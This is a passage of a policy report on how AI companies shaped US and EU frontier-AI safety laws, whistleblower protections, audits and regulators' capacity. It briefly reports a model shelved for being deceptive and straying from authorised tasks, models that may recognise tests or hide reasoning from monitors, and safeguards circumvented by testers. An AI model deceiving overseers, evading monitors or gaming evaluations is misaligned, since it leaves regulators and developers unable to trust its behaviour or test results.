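A smaller group, the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a danger when no one has broken a law. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell the board about reports every quarter.

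The law's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or outside firms that evaluate models, though companies often use both for safety testing. Because of how the law defines catastrophic risk, an engineer who thought a model might kill 40 people would be protected for saying so only if the company had also broken a law. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, although the employee can also sue for damages.

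Much of this narrowing came late. The San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53 left a committee on 29 August 2025 with one weakening amendment, and that lawmakers had made dozens more changes by 5 September. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is probably too strong, since LawAI considers the wider range of things employees can report to be the law's main success. Luskin (2025) also thinks the protections miss the mark, but credits the law with requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace.

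The bigger difficulty is that most employees are protected if they report that a company violated its safety plan, but not if they report that the plan itself is inadequate. If a company fully complies with a vague plan, an engineer outside the safety staff who thinks the plan is dangerously weak has no violation to report. A safety specialist could report the danger, but would have to show reasonable grounds for believing it exists, and the tests that might provide those grounds are unreliable for loss of control.

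### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

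OpenAI made other sacrifices that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring. It also introduced an alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models that can block a model even from internal use.

These decisions suggest that companies sometimes keep a costly standard even when no outsider makes them. As far as is known, no official ordered the delay, which probably cost OpenAI a lot of revenue.

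But OpenAI was under outside pressure. The California Attorney General's Office says in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, before OpenAI shelved the model. The company also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or strays from its task. OpenAI would find it harder to hold back a model that worked well for customers but might help a few of them build a weapon.

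Alignment tests are more informative when a model fails than when it passes. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure was good evidence of a problem, and OpenAI acted on it. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, outsiders could not be sure whether the new model was better behaved or only better at recognising the tests.

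## How far did AI companies shape the rules they must follow?

AI companies and their trade groups had a lot of influence on the American safety laws and mostly used it to weaken them. Between draft and law, California's bills lost a state oversight division and a yearly audit, and New York's lost a ban on releasing dangerous models. But the record seldom shows who asked for a particular cut, and people disagree about how much each one hurt the public, so few of these cuts clearly meet the strict definition of capture.

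### What people close to policy have seen

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people at ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

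The interviewer showed each person a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

| **Channel** | **What it means** | **Interviews that named it** |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or steering the research that policymakers rely on | 10 |
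| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only the helpful parts | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers deferring to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, dinners, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stalling the bodies that write standards | 1 |

Safety plans are an example of agenda-setting. Some interviewees worried that voluntary plans such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for regulation, and within two years California had made the format compulsory. Wei and colleagues point out that agenda-setting isn't always harmful, and the companies had the most experience of writing such plans. But legislators therefore started from a document in which the company chooses its own danger thresholds and judges its own results.

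Most interviewees feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought this made no sense for companies that can afford billion-dollar training runs.

These counts measure how often interviewees mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy, so lobbying isn't necessarily three times as powerful as donations. The sample was not random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before any of the American laws existed, and most interviewees did not think then that the industry had captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulating AI, which suggests that it would be hard to agree on what the public interest requires.

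Comparing drafts of a bill is a more direct way to see what changed, though it doesn't always reveal why.

### The evaluators California removed

SB 1047 is the clearest case in which a named company asked for a provision to be cut from a bill and succeeded. The bill originally included a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee the largest developers. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators in a letter to remove the office and to stop the state from suing over most poor safety practices before they had caused harm. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made both changes in August but rejected some of the company's other requests. In a statement quoted by CoinGeek, he said "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed".

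The weakened bill kept the Board of Frontier Models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the board would have worked with a state agency to issue guidance, update the rules on which models the bill covered, and set standards for audits, which is more than the advisory role people often describe. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance, and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted records. So the bill would still have put more people in a position to judge a safety plan than any state law does today, except perhaps Illinois's.

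OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the amendments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after pressure from 165 opponents on the industry's side, according to the San Francisco Public Press. He said he vetoed it because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security. He then appointed a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended independent assessment of AI companies.

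Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not at first require an audit. The committee added the requirement on 16 July 2025 by a vote of 9 to 0, despite the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Starting in 2030, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a developer was following its plan and whether the plan was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's safety practices. The second check went a little beyond compliance, because an auditor could have criticised a plan for being vague.

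An analysis by the California Legislature lists 13 changes made by recent amendments to the bill, ending with those of 5 September, and nearly all of them eased the burden on developers. Legislators removed the audit requirement, which had been in the bill for seven weeks, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. In the earlier model, even a $10 million fine would have justified spending only $2.5 million on a real plan, far below the assumed cost, so losing the audit probably mattered more than lowering the fine.

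Nobody has said publicly who asked for the audit to be removed. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved. A Senate committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld communications with Wiener. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a technology trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic.

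The companies' role in narrowing the whistleblower protections is better documented. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do to the companies.

One reasonable argument against the audit was that AI auditing lacked agreed standards and auditors struggled to get access to models, as several people had warned in comments on the experts' draft report. But the committee had delayed the requirement until 2030 for that reason. Without a future requirement, people have less reason to train auditors or develop standards, so the shortage of both is likely to last longer.

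### New York's rewrite

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Accounts differ on whether the original Act also required an audit. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, says it required a yearly compliance audit, which the 2026 amendment dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says the audit was in the bill as introduced but not in the final version. If legislators had already removed the audit, Governor Hochul can't be blamed for that cut.

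In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the bill with its whole text crossed out and replaced almost verbatim with wording from SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The American Prospect reported that the new text dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. One person told Transformer that there was little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill.

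Legislative leaders then won some concessions, City & State New York (2025) reported. The final law requires developers to describe their plans "in detail" and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But it has no ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones.

Lobbying is easier to trace in New York than in California. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill, and Transformer found that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was especially active against it. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied Hochul to align the bill with SB 53. Hochul proposed something very close to this.

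Transformer's sources said Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act went further than Tech:NYC, New York City's technology lobby, had been pushing for, and that Tech:NYC preferred some of the act's wording to California's. This suggests Hochul wasn't simply doing as the industry asked. She may have wanted the two states' laws to match for reasons of her own.

### Access to the EU Code

Nearly 1,000 participants took part in drafting the EU Code of Practice. The European Commission also invited the companies that make general-purpose models to separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting, because they would be the ones to sign it. In April 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that civil society organisations had much less access and had to rely largely on written comments and voting for questions online.

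The industry had lobbied just as hard while the EU was negotiating the AI Act itself. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. Their interviewees described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing thresholds. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

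Access alone did not determine how strict the rules became. Companies had the most access during the drafting of the Code, yet it is the only one of the four regimes that gives officials the unredacted plan. It also requires outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign it. The companies may have prevented something stricter, but the drafters couldn't negotiate away duties that the AI Act had already imposed, whereas legislators in California and New York could still amend every duty.

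### Are safety laws a way to hold back rivals?

Some critics think the leading companies wanted these laws to burden their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI at the time, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. His accusation fits Stigler's description of capture, in which established firms seek rules that newcomers can't afford.

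Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 makes the charge somewhat plausible. The company told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, had said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because compliance then costs it little while its competitors have to catch up.

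Amodei replied to the criticism that month by pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He also said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

The exemption answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but a fixed cost can still burden some large companies more than others. If a real safety plan cost $20 million, that would be 4% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.1% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. But the smaller company would also have trained a model above the computing threshold, which the California committee estimates costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost of a safety plan is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

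The dispute over the exemption also contradicts Sacks's theory, because the request that would have burdened small competitors came from the bill's critics. The committee took the exemption's original threshold of $100 million from a proposal by Anthropic, and Anthropic praised the final bill for sparing smaller companies. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group, all of which wanted the bill changed, complained that it exempted small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a risky model. They may have been right about the risk, and Newsom's experts had made the same point.

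If safety laws protect large companies, it is also hard to see why OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, or why Anthropic worked to weaken it. Sacks could answer that he accused only Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer and so gains from laws that reward care. That may well be true, but a law can help both Anthropic and the public, and Sacks would have to show that the public lost.

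Companies and investors can also benefit from accusing others of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some who do, including Andreessen Horowitz, which later funded the campaign against state AI laws.

### Did the companies hollow out the rules?

The opposite charge is that the industry accepted safety laws only after removing whatever would have constrained it. The San Francisco Public Press calls the New York amendment a "wholesale rewrite" and a demonstration of wealthy industries' power over lawmakers. The drafting history supports much of this charge, but some companies have since asked for stricter rules.

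In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which quotes the essay at length, also describes a framework Anthropic published with it. Evaluators would read the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, and say publicly whether the analysis was rigorous and whether they disagreed with it. This review would come much closer to an adequacy check than anything in the state laws.

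Nine months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Amodei explains the change by saying that dangers that used to be abstract are now clearly here, and models did become much more capable in those months. A cynic would say that the company risks little by requesting a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. The company's private comments on the details of such a bill, when it is close to passing, will be a better test of its sincerity. Wei and colleagues note that many companies have supported regulation more warmly in public than in private.

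OpenAI's position is also mixed. It has backed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that includes outside audits, and proposed a federal framework that would override state laws. Wei and colleagues list weak federal rules that displace stronger state ones as a possible result of capture, so how to judge OpenAI's proposal depends on how strict the federal rules would be. Anthropic also told California's legislators that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Trade associations still oppose SB 813, a California bill to set standards for AI auditors, so the industry has no single position.

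### Campaign money in 2026

By the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their investors were funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC, opposes most state regulation of AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its main opponent is the Public First network, which supports safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of that network, on condition that the money be used to educate the public about AI policy, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

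Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups favouring rapid innovation had spent $22 million on the elections and groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

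The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost in June. Of the $50.7 million they spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing him, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The AI industry's election spending went badly in November 2026. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had together put $74.7 million behind the losing side and $28.3 million behind the winning side in the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer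 judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that the issue of AI had decided few votes outside some local races.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that had backed many Republicans was going to lose whatever voters thought about AI. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether this kind of spending works. Spending could also work without winning elections, if a legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one primary decides not to sponsor the next safety bill, though nobody can count the bills deterred this way.

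### Which of these episodes were capture?

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a change counts as capture only if the industry deliberately brought it about and the public lost by it.

| **Episode** | **Did companies seek it?** | **Did the public lose?** | **Was it capture?** |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 loses its oversight division | Yes, Anthropic in writing | Not from this cut, since the bill never became law | No |
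| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Yes, OpenAI, Google, Meta and many others | Disputed | Not shown; he gave reasons of his own |
| SB 53 loses its audit | Not on record | Probably | Not shown |
| SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers | Yes, according to a co-sponsor | Probably | Likely |
| New York rewrites the RAISE Act | Yes, OpenAI and Leading the Future | Probably | Likely; the strongest case |
| Companies get extra access to the drafters of the EU Code | They used it | Unclear | Not shown |
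| Anthropic supports SB 53 | Yes | No sign of it | No |
| Super PACs spend on the midterms | Yes | Not so far | No |

The RAISE Act is the strongest case for capture because critics can identify exactly what the public lost. The original bill would have let the state punish a company for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass death, even if the company had followed its own safety plan. OpenAI and its allies asked for California's weaker text, and Governor Hochul proposed it. A defender of the change could reply that nobody in New York's government knew how to tell a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one, so the ban would have been enforced arbitrarily or not at all. That objection is serious, but it supports hiring people who can judge the risk, and the original text at least gave them something to enforce. Critics have a weaker case that lobbying caused the change,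 since Hochul might have wanted to match California anyway.

If this was capture, it was weak capture, because New Yorkers are better off with published plans, incident reports and modest fines than with no law.

To meet the definition, an industry must also get its way "consistently or repeatedly". Between August 2024 and December 2025, three bills in two states moved in the direction the industry preferred shortly before they reached a governor or became law. Three such changes are harder to explain as ordinary compromise than one would be, although legislators tend to soften bills of every kind as a vote approaches.

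Comparing drafts probably understates the companies' influence, because it misses rules that never appeared in any draft. All three bills started from the companies' own idea of a safety plan, and none would have required developers to get a licence, which some advocates had wanted in 2023. But the companies' influence has limits. Illinois legislators passed a yearly audit requirement for the largest developers in 2026, less than a year after California dropped its own.

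## Can governments judge the plans, and do they have reason to?

Most governments can't yet judge whether a safety plan is adequate. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to do so but is short of specialists. Britain has specialists at its AI Security Institute, which has no legal power. The American states have few specialists and little legal power, and the federal government's testing centre reportedly spent part of 2026 under orders to stop work. Officials also have more to gain from suing a company after an accident than from reading its plan beforehand.

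| | **People and money** | **Access by law** | **What it can check** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's emergency office (Cal OES)** | 1,914 posts and $3 billion proposed for 2026–27, for emergencies of every kind | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Neither compliance nor adequacy; it collects reports |
| **California's attorney general** | Eight posts and $2 million a year, estimated for an earlier draft of SB 53 | The published plans, and whatever a subpoena brings in | Compliance |
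| **New York's new office** | The law takes effect in January 2027 | Summaries of risk; the full plan only if it makes a rule requiring that | Compliance |
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | Its predecessor got up to $10 million for 2024 | None; companies cooperate by agreement | It tests models, but has no formal role in judging plans |
| **EU AI Office** | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of them working on safety | Unredacted plans, internal documents and the models themselves | Compliance and adequacy |
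| **UK AI Security Institute** | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year | None; companies cooperate by agreement | It tests models and safeguards, but has no formal role in judging plans |

### California's emergency office and attorney general

Cal OES collects the incident reports and risk summaries that SB 53 requires, and the attorney general can sue developers that break the law, but neither has a duty to read the safety plans.

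The California Senate Budget Committee lists nine divisions within Cal OES, including Recovery, Homeland Security and the Seismic Safety Commission, but none for AI. The office oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, so some of its staff could probably understand a report about hacking. They would have less expertise to draw on if a developer reported that a model had hidden its reasoning from its monitors. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries developers must file every quarter, even if nothing has changed, could become "a mere administrative formality" unless Cal OES analyses them. The foundation is a libertarian think tank, so this worry isn't confined to people who want stricter laws.

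The attorney general's staff are mostly lawyers. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, told the California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) that it would need eight more people and about $2 million a year to enforce the bill. It asked for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and some money for consultants, which leaves at most about $250,000 a year per post. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, enough to pay for six of those posts for a year. The department may have ended up with fewer people, because its estimate also covered work that legislators later moved to Cal OES or dropped.

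California could afford experts. Ten specialists at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, about 0.3% of the proposed Cal OES budget. But civil service rules rarely allow such salaries, and voters might not like them. A ballot measure proposed in January 2026 would have created a separate California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026), but the state still has no such commission.

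In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) answered critics who thought New York's attorney general would have too few resources to enforce the original RAISE Act. He argued that all regulators are short of resources, so the objection would count against any law. He is right that this is a poor reason to reject a law. But lacking expertise is worse than lacking staff, because an overworked fraud prosecutor can still recognise fraud, while an office without specialists may not notice that a safety plan is bad.

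### New York and Washington

New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department may suit the work, because bank examiners already read confidential documents and judge whether a bank's controls are adequate for the risks it takes. But it has no comparable experience with AI models, and the RAISE Act sets no minimum standard for the plans. How well the office judges safety plans will depend on whom it hires and whether it uses its power to demand the full plans.

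The federal government's specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and can't compel anyone to cooperate. Federal pay rules cap most salaries at just under $200,000.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and the White House began to take AI risk more seriously. CAISI should have been the obvious body to consult. But according to Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done* (2026), senior officials fired its new director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his arrival. The rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not talk to other agencies. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who has since joined OpenAI, wrote that he knew of nobody in the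 administration with experience at the frontier of AI.

### Brussels and London

The AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can both read an unredacted plan and order a company to do better. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

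Under the Act, the office can hire independent experts to test a model. The Commission can make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a company that refuses access. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a danger that its own staff have missed. A fine in the first few months would be surprising, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

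The office may not have enough people to use these powers. Many of its staff work on research funding, innovation and other policy, and the experts who led the drafting of the Code thought its safety unit was too small. The Commission pays the office's technical specialists on the same scales as its other contract staff. The office is also part of the Commission, whose leaders must consider trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. An order to withdraw an American model would therefore be a diplomatic decision as well as a technical one.

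Britain's AI Security Institute has had more success in hiring. It has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, which is a lot for the British civil service but far less than the companies pay. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that finding them was getting harder. Its experts took about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours with another model released six months later.

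An adequacy check needs results like these. If a developer's plan relies on a safeguard that can be broken in ten minutes, an expert can say with some confidence that the plan is weak. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break is better, but a determined terrorist could spend that long. But the institute isn't a regulator. It can't demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine, and a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating, which gives the institute some reason to be tactful. There is no evidence that it has softened a finding to keep its access, but if it had, outsiders probably wouldn't know.

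### Trust but verify

California's approach is called "trust but verify", a name taken from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the report after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The state trusts companies to design their own safety measures, because they have most of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind those measures. Government bodies then check whether the companies' claims are true.

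*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

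Critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reply that SB 53 relies on trust without verification. ARI also argued that a company could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company can drop a promise by publishing a new version of its plan, though it must explain the change. SB 53 also does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already on sale.

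The California Report supports much of this criticism. It says that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco companies, which misled the public despite the available evidence, and calls for independent verification of what AI companies say. SB 53 provides very little verification. The attorney general can demand documents once he suspects a company, and employees can give him reasons to, but a plan that is merely weak seldom arouses suspicion.

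Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic questions as open, such as how detailed a plan should be and how officials should sort through the incident reports. The law had been in force for ten months by then, so companies had been writing plans and officials had been receiving reports without settled answers to these questions.

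### California's November recommendations

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that would fill most of these gaps. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

- baseline standards for all AI companies, set by the state and not by the companies;
- compulsory independent testing while a company trains, develops and deploys a model;
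- broader incident reporting, and verified procedures for containing or shutting down a model, with authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

No developer has to follow these recommendations until the legislature passes a law. Newsroom America reports in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January. But a California bill usually takes effect the January after it passes, so anything passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a faster start would need a two-thirds vote or a special route such as emergency powers. He also expects resistance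 from the federal Department of Justice, which has a task force that targets state AI laws.

State standards would be the biggest change, because officials could then reject a plan for being inadequate. Somebody would have to write those standards, though, and for loss of control nobody yet knows what an adequate safeguard looks like. The four outside experts named as advisers on the recommendations know a great deal about technology policy, law and ethics. None is mainly a machine learning engineer or a biologist, so the state would need other people for the technical work. (Newsom has also signed two laws on private AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which the next section covers.)

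The problem with the shutdown power is timing. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, so a state official with authority to order a shutdown would have heard even later. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to life. The power would be of little use without much faster reporting and someone on duty who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm.

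### Why officials wait for an accident

California elects its attorney general, and suing over a famous accident is a good way to show voters that he is doing his job. His office announced its case against OpenAI under the headline "It's the Golden State, not the Wild West". Voters are unlikely to hear that he spent a week reading safety plans, and if he found the plans weak, SB 53 would give him no grounds to sue.

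Attorney General Rob Bonta moved quickly after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. He announced an investigation in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. He had still announced no action on the Midas Project's complaint of February 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since that complaint may have been wrong, and since harm produces evidence that a prosecutor needs.

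Lawsuits after an accident can still make companies more careful. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost far more than SB 53's maximum fine. But Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. If that is true, a competent inspector might have foreseen it before July, but California had nobody assigned to do that.

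Other officials have used similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its law against unfair and deceptive practices, claiming that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence while the company assured users it was safe (Associated Press, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. CBS News reported in October that the agency had sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

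The FTC has no special authority over AI safety plans, so it is relying on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. A vague plan would be hard to challenge as deceptive, but an unfairness case could address the safeguards themselves. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel company Wyndham on the theory that its poor computer security was an unfair practice. On that reasoning, the FTC could challenge an AI developer for bad safeguards even if the developer had described them honestly. That would be close to judging whether the safeguards were adequate, although the FTC would have to show that the practice had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.

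### Officials who refuse by default

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was too harsh on the AI industry, whereas capture theory predicts that officials will be too lenient. President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a testing programme for frontier models that was supposed to be voluntary. The administration then revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small number of American companies.

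Ball argued that this amounted to a licensing system in which nobody, including the officials in charge, knew how to get a licence. He predicted that the officials would refuse every request for a general release as long as they had no standard.

Officials' caution is easy to understand. Suppose an official cares only about avoiding blame, and expects a thousand times more of it for approving a model that causes a disaster than for holding back a safe one. That official would approve a model only if the chance of disaster were below about one in a thousand. With today's tests, nobody can show that the chance is that low for a model that may recognise when it is being tested. Critics of drug regulation have long complained that officials there fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. A published standard would help because an official who followed it would have a defence if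 something went wrong.

Refusing by default has drawbacks. Developers earn back much of the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so Ball thought every week of delay hurt them. He also argued that companies improve their safeguards by watching how people use a model, which they can't do if it isn't released. Both points have some force, though the second is weaker for models that could do irreversible harm on first use. Ball disclosed that he was about to join one of the two companies affected.

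The refusals didn't last. By November Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models to the public, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Officials may have worked out what a safe model looks like, but they could also have given way to commercial pressure or become used to the risk.

A government that is keeping the industry's best products off the market is hard to describe as captured. But the episode may have given companies a new reason to seek influence, because a developer facing an unpredictable veto would want a clear standard and a hand in writing it. Ball himself suggested starting from the companies' own safety plans because he thought they were the best material available.

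### The same few experts

Governments, companies and think tanks are recruiting from the same small group of people. The Carnegie report lists 18 writers and advisers and notes where some of them have gone since. Cuéllar, who had also helped lead the California Report, is now at Anthropic. Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, then at Oxford, now works for Cal OES, the office that receives reports from both companies. Another adviser, Mark Ghilarducci, is a former director of Cal OES.

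People who helped explain how California should check AI companies now work for those companies, and one works for the state. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety in California state legislation. With a pool this small, officials who refused to talk to anyone with industry ties would have few knowledgeable people left to ask.

None of this proves capture. Taking a later job does not show that anyone shaped the report to please a future employer, and the studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers found that the prospect of a future job can make officials either more lenient or tougher. The report also does not especially favor companies, since it calls for stronger evaluation and for the government to get more information.

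A subtler risk is cultural capture. People who have worked together for years may come to share assumptions about what a reasonable plan looks like, even if nobody intends it. As Chen's move shows, people also go in the other direction. Cal OES needs people who can understand the reports it receives, and it will struggle to find them among those who have never worked with anyone at an AI company.

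## Can private auditors or insurers do the judging?

Private auditors can probably check whether AI developers follow their own safety plans, and Illinois will require such audits from 2028. Few auditors could yet judge whether a plan is adequate, and most schemes that might give them that job would let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Insurers would have a better reason to be strict, because they lose money when a client causes harm, but they can't cover the worst AI catastrophes. Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outside evaluators unusually deep access under voluntary agreements.

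### Buying oversight on a market

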